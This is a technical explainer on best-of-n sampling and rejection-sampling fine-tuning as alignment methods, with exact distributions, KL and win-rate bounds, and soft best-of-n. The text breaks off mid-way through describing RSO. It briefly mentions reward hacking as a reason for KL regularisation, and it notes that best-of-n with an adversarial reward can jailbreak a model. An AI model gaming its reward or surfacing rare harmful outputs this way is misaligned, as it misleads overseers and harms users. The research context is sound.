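# Best-of-n and rejection sampling as alignment methods: theoretical justification and guarantees

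## What the two methods do and what a justification would have to show

A large language model first learns to continue text. Its developers then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who read them. When human judgements guide this adjustment, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps: train a model that can follow questions, collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model.

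Best-of-n sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning are two ways of doing the last step. Best-of-n draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model on answers selected this way. Developers adopted both because they were easy and seemed to work, and most of the theory came later.

### Best-of-n, step by step

Fix a prompt x. The reference policy, written π_ref(y|x), is the language model from which the candidates come, seen as a probability distribution over responses y. The reward model, written r̂(x, y), is a second model that gives each response a single number. The procedure is then:

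1. Draw n responses y₁, …, yₙ independently from π_ref.
2. Compute the score r̂(x, yᵢ) of each one.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

Best-of-n doesn't change the language model's weights, but it takes more computation per answer because the model has to generate n responses to deliver one. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding ten to each doesn't change which response is selected.

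*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation algorithms, allows the n candidates to come from any procedure that yields a list, including beam search. The definition above is narrower because calculations about best-of-n generally need independent draws from one fixed distribution. That distribution depends on the sampling settings as well as the model's weights, so changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, gives a different reference policy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, found that the best temperature for choosing among 10 to 100 outputs of one model was 1.2 to 1.3.

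### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it refers to a procedure with an exact guarantee. *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (von Neumann, 1961; first printed in 1951) gives a small example with a biased coin. The procedure tosses the coin twice, discards both tosses and starts again if they agree, and reports the first toss if they differ. Heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so the result is exactly fair. Because the procedure wastes tosses, it is at most a quarter as efficient as tossing a fair coin.

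The general version starts from a target distribution q that is hard to sample and a proposal distribution p that is easy. It needs a constant M such that q(y)/p(y) never exceeds M. Draw y from p, accept it with probability q(y)/(M·p(y)), and otherwise discard it and draw again. The chance that a round both proposes y and accepts it is

p(y) · q(y)/(M·p(y)) = q(y)/M.

Summing this over all y gives 1/M, the probability that a round ends in acceptance. Dividing the first quantity by 1/M gives q(y), so accepted draws follow the target exactly, and it takes M rounds on average to get one. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that M often grows exponentially with the dimension of the problem, which makes acceptances very rare. From here on, "exact rejection sampling" refers to this procedure.

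Alignment papers use "rejection sampling" to mean something else. Xiong and colleagues remark that many of them mean best-of-n, while others mean the fine-tuning method. Von Neumann's procedure starts with a target distribution and accepts or rejects each draw on its own, so the number of draws is random. Best-of-n fixes the number of draws, compares them with one another and always returns one, so a mediocre response gets through if the other n − 1 are worse. It doesn't yet have a target distribution for its output to match, so the proof above doesn't carry over.

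Lambert describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning in four stages: choose prompts and a reward model, generate several completions per prompt, select the top-scored ones, and fine-tune the starting model on them with the ordinary supervised loss. The selection step can keep the best completion for each prompt, or it can pool all the prompt-completion pairs and keep the highest-scoring pairs overall. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four completions each, the pooled rule picks two completions for one prompt and none for another, whose best score was only 0.6. Only the per-prompt rule trains on best-of-n outputs. The pooled rule compares scores across prompts, which best-of-n never does, and it changes which prompts the model is trained on.

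### The quantities that the theory uses

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual link between scores and human choices. It supposes that each response has a true reward r*, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and if the rewards differ by 3, the higher-reward response is preferred about 95% of the time. To fit r̂, developers take pairs of responses that people have compared and minimise the average of −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(other)), which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The assumption fails if majorities prefer a first response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, because no assignment of rewards can reproduce those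 choices.

The learned score differs from the true reward, r*. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls r* the gold reward and the learned score a proxy, and attributes the gap between them to annotation noise and the randomness of training. The noise is considerable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their labellers closely, but the labellers still agreed with each other on only 72% of the comparisons in the training data. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's reward models were less accurate on pairs of similar quality than on pairs where one response was clearly better. This is a problem for best-of-n with a large n, which presumably has to pick between several good candidates.

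KL divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved from the reference policy. It is the average log ratio of their probabilities, with y drawn from the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

It is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's probability mass and doubles the probability of everything else is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), away from the reference.

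Win rate compares two policies by the responses they give. It is the probability that a judge prefers a response from the first, with ties counting one half:

W(π, π′) = P(y ≻ y′) + ½·P(tie), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

Any policy has a win rate of one half against itself. A win rate also depends on the judge. When Meta compared its chat model with ChatGPT, the Meta model's lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge than with Meta's own reward model, though *Llama 2* still reports a win rate above 60% for the latest version.

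The last piece is an objective that puts reward and distance together. The KL-regularised objective asks for the policy π that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π,

where β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for charging that price. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it stops the policy from straying too far from the outputs on which the reward model trained. *Llama 2* adds that it reduces reward hacking, where outputs score high with the reward model and low with people.

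This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a line of algebra. Solve the formula for r̂, which gives r̂ = β·log(π_β/π_ref) + β·log Z(x), and put this into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel and what remains is

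β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so the tilted policy is the unique maximiser. When β is large, this policy stays close to the reference policy, and as β falls towards zero, it puts all its weight on the highest-scoring responses. Xiong and colleagues call it the Gibbs policy and write η for β.

The tilted policy is much easier to write down than to sample from, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers therefore usually approximate it by training a model, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Best-of-n uses neither β nor Z(x), and part of justifying it theoretically is determining whether it still comes close to the tilted policy.

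### Where the methods came from

Best-of-n first appeared in this literature as a side experiment. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were using PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and in an appendix they described a simple alternative in which they sampled N summaries, scored them and kept the best. They tried values of N from 8 to 512 and described the result as a mildly optimised policy that needs no training. They also used its samples as some of the data for later reward models.

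A year later, best-of-n was the main method in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). They trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, first by imitating human demonstrations, and then applied what they called "rejection sampling (best-of-n)" with 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to those single answers 58% of the time. The comparison is uneven because best-of-64 uses 64 times as much computation on each answer, and Nakano and colleagues list this first among their possible explanations for the difference. Another explanation, specific to browsing, is that many attempts let the model visit many more websites and evaluate what it found with hindsight. These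 explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not distinguish between them.

Meta then used selection for training. *Llama 2* describes successive rounds in which the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated several answers per prompt, the reward model selected the best, and Meta fine-tuned on the selected answers. Meta also trained the smaller models on the large model's selected answers. This was the only RLHF algorithm Meta used up to the fourth round, after which it was followed by PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same selection step, typically with 10 to 30 samples per prompt, and the highest-scoring answer went into the fine-tuning data.

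Both methods are still in use. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on techniques related to best-of-n. In training, *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes a stage after reinforcement learning in which developers filter a large number of the model's outputs and mix those that pass into a fine-tuning set, often of around 800,000 examples.

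The word "rejection" can describe a method only loosely, as a smaller case from September 2026 shows. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) builds a training corpus for a recommender system by sampling five reasoning traces for each user history and scoring how useful each one is for prediction. Discarding traces that scored zero or below had little effect because few did. Most of the gain came from ranking the five traces and keeping the best, and it tended to be smaller on data where the five scores were close.

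### What would count as a justification

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, and writes that "no canonical implementation or explanation of why it works so well exists". Part of what's missing is practical guidance, such as which prompts to use and where in the pipeline the step belongs. For these practical questions, Lambert suggests experiments that pair each run with a control that picks completions at random. If the reward-selected run doesn't beat the random one, the reward model or the samples are giving no useful signal in that setup. This is a good test of one setup, but it can't show what selection does in general.

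A general answer could take at least four forms, and they are easy to run together.

The most modest justification is an exact formula for the probability that best-of-n returns each response, given π_ref, r̂ and n. One can use it to compute the KL divergence or the win rate, but it doesn't follow that the distribution is a good one.

A stronger claim is that best-of-n solves, or nearly solves, a stated optimisation problem. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) repeats one such claim in passing, that best-of-n asymptotically optimises the KL-regularised objective. Assessing any such result requires checking whether a developer would want to maximise the objective and what the proof assumes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* objects that existing justifications rely on structural assumptions about the language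 model and the reward model.

A justification could also start from how often people prefer one response to another, instead of from a score. These preferences may contain cycles that no Bradley-Terry reward can explain. If selecting the winner among several samples turned out to be the sensible policy in a game over these preferences, the method's justification would rest on the preferences themselves.

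Finally, there are guarantees on the true reward r* when r̂ is wrong. These probably matter most to someone deploying a model. Neither an exact description nor an optimality proof provides them, because a policy can maximise r̂ perfectly and still give people worse answers.

A toy case helps to keep these claims apart. Suppose that one prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
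|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

The rewards are the reward model's scores, so C is the best answer only if the reward model ranks it correctly. C is also the response the reference policy gives least often, which is when selection makes the most difference. The example is unrealistic in one way, because with only three possible responses, several of the n draws will often be the same, whereas a language model writing whole paragraphs will almost never repeat itself word for word.

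## Exact calculations: the distribution that best-of-n produces

Best-of-n is simple enough that one can calculate the probability of every response it might return, given the reference policy and the scores. The formulas below omit the prompt x because it stays fixed.

### The formula without ties

Suppose that no two responses share a score, and that the reference policy gives each response so little probability that it never produces the same one twice. Let F(y), the quantile of a response y, be the probability that a random response from the reference policy scores no higher than y. A response with F(y) = 0.9 outscores 90% of the reference policy's responses.

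For best-of-n to return y, one of the n draws has to be y and the other n − 1 have to score lower. There are n choices for which draw is y. That draw contributes the reference density π_ref(y), and each of the others scores lower with probability F(y). The density of the best-of-n policy is therefore

π_n(y) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from this formula to argue that best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate.

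The density ratio n · F(y)^(n−1) equals n for the best response and drops quickly as quality falls. With n = 4, the median response has a ratio of 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so best-of-4 produces responses of that quality half as often as the reference policy does. The ratio passes 1 at the 63rd percentile. With n = 64, it passes 1 at about the 94th percentile, so all responses below that level are rarer than under the reference policy.

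### Responses that can repeat

A real language model chooses from a discrete set of responses, and some of them come up more than once in n draws. The calculation then needs a second quantile, F⁻(y), the probability that a random response scores strictly lower than y. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. If different responses have different scores, best-of-n returns y exactly when the first of these happens without the second, so

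π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this for any finite set of responses.

In the three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C scores highest and A lowest. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. It returns A or B if C never appears, which has probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096. B is therefore returned with probability 0.347 and C with probability 0.590, which makes C the most likely response even though it is the least likely under the reference distribution.

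Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, get an equivalent formula by asking where y first appears among the draws. If it first appears in position i, the i − 1 earlier draws must score strictly lower and the n − i later ones must score no higher. Adding up the positions gives

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · F(y)^(n−1) · Σᵢ (F⁻(y)/F(y))^(i−1), with i running from 1 to n.

For B, this gives 0.3 × 0.512 × 2.26 = 0.347, as before. The sum at the end corrects for repeats and lies between 1 and n. When y is rare, F⁻(y) and F(y) are almost equal, so the sum is close to n and the formula approaches the one without ties.

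**The density ratio never exceeds n**, because in Sessa and colleagues' version it is a sum of n terms, F⁻(y)^(i−1) · F(y)^(n−i), and none is larger than 1. In the example the ratios are 0.125 for A, 1.16 for B and 2.95 for C. C's ratio is well below 4 because the four draws can include several copies of C, and best-of-4 returns only one.

Different responses sometimes share a score, for example when the reward model is a checker that only passes or fails an answer. If the procedure breaks ties at random, the formula gives the total probability of the tied group, and responses within the group keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference model. If a single sample passes the check with probability p, the response selected by best-of-n passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

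### Only the ranking matters

These formulas depend on the scores only through the quantiles F and F⁻, so applying any strictly increasing transformation to the scores, even a different one for each prompt, leaves the best-of-n policy unchanged. If the reward model gave C a score of 200 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return C 59% of the time, while a tilted policy with β = 1 would return it almost always.

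Gui and colleagues consider this an advantage of best-of-n, because they take preference judgements to reveal only the order of responses. Someone who trusts the Bradley-Terry model would disagree, since the size of the reward gaps also matters in that model. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that ignoring the scale of rewards makes selection more robust to reward hacking. This seems plausible for a reward model that occasionally gives absurdly high scores, but a response with such a score still ranks first. Another drawback is that best-of-n treats a trivial improvement and a huge one alike if they occupy the same places in the ranking.

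A second consequence is that the best of n draws from a best-of-m policy has the same distribution as the best of n × m draws from the original model, because taking the best of n raises the distribution function F to the power n. Six rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-64, if each round samples exactly from the previous round's distribution.

### How far selection moves the model

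Without ties, the KL divergence follows from the density ratio in a few lines. Let U be the quantile of the returned response. The log of its density ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log U, and the KL divergence is the average of this. U is the largest of n independent uniform numbers, so U^n is itself uniform. The log of a uniform number averages −1, which means that log U averages −1/n. Hence

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

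Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against the reference policy. The comparison involves n + 1 responses drawn from the reference policy, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent, and each is equally likely to be the best.

The table gives both formulas alongside the exact values for the three-response example.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Win rate by the formula | KL in the example | Win rate in the example |
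|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.141 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.773 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 1.470 | 0.893 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 | 1.609 | 0.900 |
| 256 | 4.549 | 0.996 | 1.609 | 0.900 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 64 draws to 256 quadruples the sampling compute but raises the win rate by only about one percentage point, while the KL divergence grows by nearly 1.4 nats.

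Readers without a feel for nats may find total variation a better guide. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a formula for its maximum under best-of-n, which is 47% at n = 4 and 92% at n = 64. So best-of-64 is a very different policy from the one it samples, although its KL divergence is only about 3 nats.

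### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

For years, researchers used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Mroueh lists the OpenAI papers on summarisation and WebGPT among the works that did so. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound for real language models.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With n = 10, selection returns the better output almost every time, and the true KL divergence is 0.685 nats, against 1.403 by the formula. The true value can never exceed log 2, or 0.693, which is the divergence when the model always gives the better output, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. In the three-response example, the KL divergence also levels off, at log 5, because C has a reference probability of one fifth.

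*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a short proof of the upper bound, and Mroueh gives a similar one that uses exponential instead of uniform variables. The responses can be laid out along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of score, each with a length equal to its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy is then the same as picking a uniform point and returning the response that covers it, while best-of-n picks n points and uses the largest. The KL divergence between the largest of n points and a single point is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Mapping points to responses merges all the points that fall under the same response, and by the data-processing inequality, merging cannot increase a KL divergence. Mroueh also shows that equality holds if there are infinitely many responses, no two share a score, and the reward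 distribution is continuous and strictly increasing, but no model that generates text of limited length meets these conditions exactly.

How much the merging matters depends on how often the model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the truth by

2n(n − 1) · Σ π_ref(y)²,

where the sum is the chance that two draws from the reference policy coincide. If no response has a probability above one in a million, this gap is at most 0.02 nats at n = 100, where the formula gives 3.6. At n = 1,000 the same bound is about 2 nats, which is too loose to be useful, although the real gap may be much smaller. In the other direction, let ε be the reference probability of the highest-scoring response. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, the gap grows at least roughly like log(nε), without limit.

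Gui and colleagues knew of this correction but thought it negligible, because a language model has so many possible responses and gives each so little probability. They specify that they mean prompts with diverse answers and no dominant one. The correction is surely negligible for an essay prompt. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on four prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", and found the formula loose even at n of about 20 for prompts that leave little room for variation. They describe the prompts as cherry-picked. They also used the model's own log-likelihood as the reward, which gives the most probable response the highest reward and so makes ε as large as it can be. They saw similar trends when they rewarded short answers instead. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which prompts to consider.

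Because of this error, published curves of reward against KL divergence overstated how far best-of-n was from the reference policy, so its true trade-off is no worse than reported.

The bound extends to blockwise best-of-n, which generates n candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n). For an answer of eight blocks with n = 4, the bound is 5.1 nats, more than best-of-256 on whole answers can reach.

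### Estimating the true KL divergence

Computing the exact value requires the probability and rank of every possible response, which nobody has for a real model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for the largest source of error, the response at the top. It treats everything below the top response as continuous and the top response as a single block of probability ε:

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε).

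When ε is the reference probability of the highest-scoring possible response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence and never exceeds the old formula. That response is usually unknown, so the practical estimator uses the reference probability of the response best-of-n returned, which the language model can compute, and averages d_n over several runs.

In the three-response example at n = 4, the estimator averages 0.61, between the true value of 0.56 and the formula's 0.636. At n = 16, the formula's error is larger and the estimator improves on it more. The formula gives 1.84, while the estimator averages 1.49, very close to the true value of 1.47.

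The proof no longer applies when the returned response is substituted into the estimator. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is still an upper bound, and tens of thousands of randomly generated cases agree with the conjecture. Individual estimates can vary a lot. In one of their constructed cases, the three best responses have probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, starting with the best. As n grows, the KL divergence flattens out, then climbs again at about n = 1,000, when the second-best response starts to appear, and once more near n = 100,000, when the best one does. The estimate from a single run depends heavily on whether it drew one of these rare responses.

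### Ties and the win rate

The win rate n/(n + 1) is also only an upper bound for discrete responses. In the argument with n + 1 draws, the win rate falls below n/(n + 1) only when three or more draws share the top score. If exactly two share it, the lone opponent is one of them with probability 2/(n + 1), and best-of-n then gets half a win. It therefore loses 1/(n + 1) on average, the same as without a tie.

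Beirami and colleagues bound this shortfall by (n − 1)/2 times the chance that two draws coincide, which is tiny when responses are varied. Unlike the KL gap, the shortfall itself can't grow without limit. It approaches ε/2 for large n, because the opponent also produces the top response with probability ε, and the result is then a tie. In the example, ε/2 is 0.1, so the win rate can't exceed 0.9 however large n is.

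### A fixed threshold instead of a fixed n

The same calculations apply to drawing responses until one reaches a set score, a rule that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. This is exact rejection sampling in von Neumann's sense, with acceptance probability 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. The target is the reference policy restricted to responses that reach the threshold. If a draw reaches the threshold with probability w, the rule needs 1/w draws on average, its KL divergence is log(1/w), and its win rate is 1 − w/2.

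With w = 1/4, the threshold rule uses four draws on average, the same number as best-of-4. Without ties, its win rate is 0.875 against 0.8 for best-of-4, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.39 against 0.636. Lowering the threshold until the KL divergences match reduces its win rate to 0.735. The threshold rule therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but less often at the same KL divergence. Unlike best-of-n, it also provides an unbiased estimate of its KL divergence that requires no probabilities. If the rule stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draw succeeds.

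### The numbers don't depend on a good reward model

Without ties, the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, and the win rate, n/(n + 1), do not depend on the quality of the reward model. A reward model that ranked every response backwards would give the same values for both. The win rate stays the same because the reward model that selects the response also judges whether it wins. Reversing the ranking in the three-response example makes best-of-4 return A, the worst response under the original ranking, 94% of the time. Best-of-4 then beats the reference policy 72% of the time under the reversed ranking, but only 28% of the time under the original one.

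KL divergence doesn't settle the matter either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* describes it as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives, and Beirami and colleagues use it that way too. Gui and colleagues are more doubtful, because policies at the same KL divergence can behave very differently. In their experiments, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

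The limit on the density ratio is more useful here, because it holds for any reward model, however bad. Best-of-n can only return a response that the reference policy produced in one of n draws. If the reference policy gives some harmful answer once in a million attempts, best-of-64 gives it at most 64 times in a million. That protection weakens in proportion to n, and Beirami and colleagues warn that an attacker can jailbreak a model by running best-of-n with an adversarial reward.

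## Sampling theory: selection as importance sampling

Best-of-n multiplies the reference policy's density at each response y by n · F(y)^(n−1). Statisticians call this density ratio an importance weight, which connects best-of-n to an older theory about how many draws from one distribution it takes to approximate another.

### Reweighting draws

Suppose that someone needs the average of a quantity f(y) under a target distribution q but can only draw from a proposal p. Importance sampling draws from p and multiplies each draw's contribution by the weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y). The average comes out right because

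Σ q(y)·f(y) = Σ p(y)·w(y)·f(y).

A response that is three times as likely under the target as under the proposal gets a weight of three. The proposal has to give some probability to every response the target can produce, because reweighting can't correct for responses that are never sampled.

If the target is the tilted policy, the weight is exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z, where Z is unknown. The usual remedy is to divide each weight by the sum of the weights over all n draws, which cancels Z. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) note that this self-normalised estimate converges to the right average as n grows, but that the shared denominator makes it much harder to analyse at a fixed n.

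In the three-response example with β = 1, the raw weights exp(r̂) are 1 for A, 2.72 for B and 7.39 for C. Suppose ten draws give five As, three Bs and two Cs. The weights total 27.9, and the two Cs contribute 14.8 of that, or 53%. This is exactly the probability of C under the tilted policy, because these ten draws match the reference probabilities. Another ten draws would give a somewhat different estimate.

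### Two weights and two targets

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares best-of-n with the tilted policy through their weights, n · F(y)^(n−1) and exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. For n = 4 and β = 1 (with the correction for repeated draws in best-of-4), the example gives:

| Response | Reference probability | Tilted weight | Tilted probability | Best-of-4 weight | Best-of-4 probability |
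|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.358 | 0.179 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.973 | 0.292 | 1.157 | 0.347 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.645 | 0.529 | 2.952 | 0.590 |

The two policies look alike here only because of the values chosen for n and β. With more draws, best-of-n targets a different distribution, and C's weight climbs towards 5, the value at which best-of-n always returns C. The tilted policy doesn't depend on n, so a procedure that targets it uses extra draws only to approximate it more accurately. Taking logs of the two weights shows that they agree everywhere only if r̂(y) equals β(n − 1) · log F(y) plus a constant, which few reward models will satisfy.

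Best-of-n therefore samples its own target exactly and efficiently. Its weight never exceeds n, so von Neumann's procedure with M = n would also need n draws on average to sample the same target, and it would require knowing F. But if the goal is to sample the tilted policy at a fixed β, best-of-n has a bias that more draws won't remove.

### The coverage coefficient and effective sample size

Uneven weights waste draws. If one draw out of a hundred carries nearly all the weight, the estimate rests on that draw alone. The coverage coefficient measures this unevenness as the average weight, taken under the target:

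C = Σ q(y)·w(y) = Σ q(y)²/p(y).

C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (w(y) − 1)² under the proposal. C is 1 if the two distributions are identical and never exceeds the largest weight, M.

*Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives the standard argument for using C to count draws. If f never differs from its target average by more than δ, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is at most δ²·C/n for large n. The average of f over n independent draws from the target would have a variance of at most δ²/n. So n weighted draws are worth about n/C draws from the target, and n/C is called the effective sample size.

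In the example, C is 0.179²/0.5 + 0.292²/0.3 + 0.529²/0.2, or about 1.75, which makes the effective sample size 57% of n. This is cautious because it covers the worst-case f. For the average reward, the actual figure is about 79%.

### Exact rejection sampling for the tilted policy

An estimate of an average isn't yet an answer to show a user, who needs a single response. Von Neumann's procedure provides one, and Z cancels from its acceptance rule too. The largest weight is M = exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest score that any response can get. Dividing a response's weight by M gives its acceptance probability, which uses only scores:

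exp((r̂(y) − r_max)/β).

In the example, A passes 13.5% of the time, B 36.8% and C always. The overall acceptance rate is 0.5 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.2, or about 0.38, so the procedure needs 2.65 draws on average. Its output follows the tilted policy exactly.

r_max is hard to know because it is a maximum over every possible response. If the guess is too high, the output is still exact but sampling is slower, taking 7.2 draws on average with a guess of 3 instead of 2. A guess that is too low is worse because it distorts the output. With a guess of 1, the procedure accepts every draw of B or C, and C's share of the output drops from 53% to 29%.

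The number of draws needed is also random, whereas a deployed system usually has a fixed budget. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) shows that the chance that none of n draws passes is at most e^(−n/M). In the example, ten draws are enough for a 99% chance that at least one passes. If none passes, the system has to fall back on something else, such as a random draw.

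### Soft best-of-n

Resampling keeps the budget fixed and always returns something. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, study the following version:

1. Draw n responses independently from the reference policy.
2. Give each one the weight exp(r̂(yᵢ)/λ), where λ is a temperature.
3. Return one of the n at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

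As λ falls to zero, the highest-scoring response takes all the weight and the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. With a very large λ it picks uniformly, which is the same as sampling once from the reference policy. For any λ in between, the output approaches the tilted policy with β = λ as n grows. It needs neither Z nor r_max. The example with λ = 1 shows it approaching:

| Response | Reference | Soft best-of-2 | Soft best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
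|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.262 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.342 | 0.338 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.304 | 0.401 | 0.529 |

The convergence proof is short. By symmetry, the probability of returning y is n times the probability that the first draw is y and the procedure selects it. The selection probability has the other n − 1 weights in its denominator. Since 1/x is convex, replacing their random sum by its average can only lower the result (Jensen's inequality), so

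π_{n,λ}(y) ≥ π_λ(y) · n/(n − 1 + w(y)),

where π_λ is the tilted policy and w(y) its density ratio. Putting this into the KL divergence and applying Jensen's inequality once more gives

KL(π_λ ‖ π_{n,λ}) ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)/n).

This is Verdun and colleagues' O(1/n) rate, where C is the coverage coefficient defined above. They write C − 1 equivalently as the squared coefficient of variation of exp(r̂/λ). The proof assumes independent draws and a finite set of responses. In the example, at n = 4, the bound is 0.171 nats and the true divergence is 0.037 nats.

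For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues bound the divergence by sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, which can be computed without knowing C. Under this bound, the number of candidates needed to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats rises steeply as the temperature falls, from 14 at λ = 0.5 to about 370 at λ = 0.2 and about 55,000 at λ = 0.1. The bound grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary best-of-n is near any tilted policy. The expected reward also converges to the tilted policy's. With M again the largest density ratio, it falls short by a fraction of at most (M − 1)/(M − 1 + n). In the example, this limit is 29% at n = 4, and the actual shortfall is 16%.

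Verdun and colleagues also claim that no rate better than 1/n is possible, but this looks mistaken. They argue that the total variation distance between the two policies is at least c/√n for some positive constant c. But the first inequality above implies that the distance is at most (M − 1)/(M − 1 + n), which is smaller than c/√n once n is large enough. The example also suggests faster convergence, since going from two candidates to four cuts the divergence from 0.125 to 0.037 nats, while a 1/n rate would only halve it. The upper bound still holds, but soft best-of-n probably converges faster than it implies.

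Phan and colleagues prove that soft best-of-n is never further from the reference policy, in KL divergence, than the tilted policy is. In the example, soft best-of-4 is 0.149 nats from the reference policy and the tilted policy is 0.323 nats from it. Using too few candidates is therefore a mild failure, because it leaves the model closer to the reference policy. Ordinary best-of-n has no such fixed limit, because its target changes as n grows.

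Phan and colleagues also show how to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy without knowing any probabilities. The estimate is log n minus the entropy of the normalised weights for one set of candidates. On average, it is at least the true divergence and exceeds the tilted policy's divergence by at most log 2, even if rewards are unbounded. A numerical search suggests that the real excess is at most about 0.15. In their tests, averaging over 16 sets of candidates gave a reliable upper bound. One test used eight possible outputs and moved the high rewards from common outputs to rare ones. This raised the divergence considerably, but an earlier bound based only on the range of the rewards stayed the same.

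### Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization

Google researchers brought von Neumann's procedure into training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They argue that the best data for estimating the tilted policy are pairs drawn from that policy, whereas DPO takes whatever pairs people happened to compare. Their method, RSO, manufactures the pairs:

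1. Train a model on human preferences to predict which of two responses is better. A response's score is the log odds that it beats a fixed baseline response.
2. Sample 64 candidates per prompt from the reference policy.
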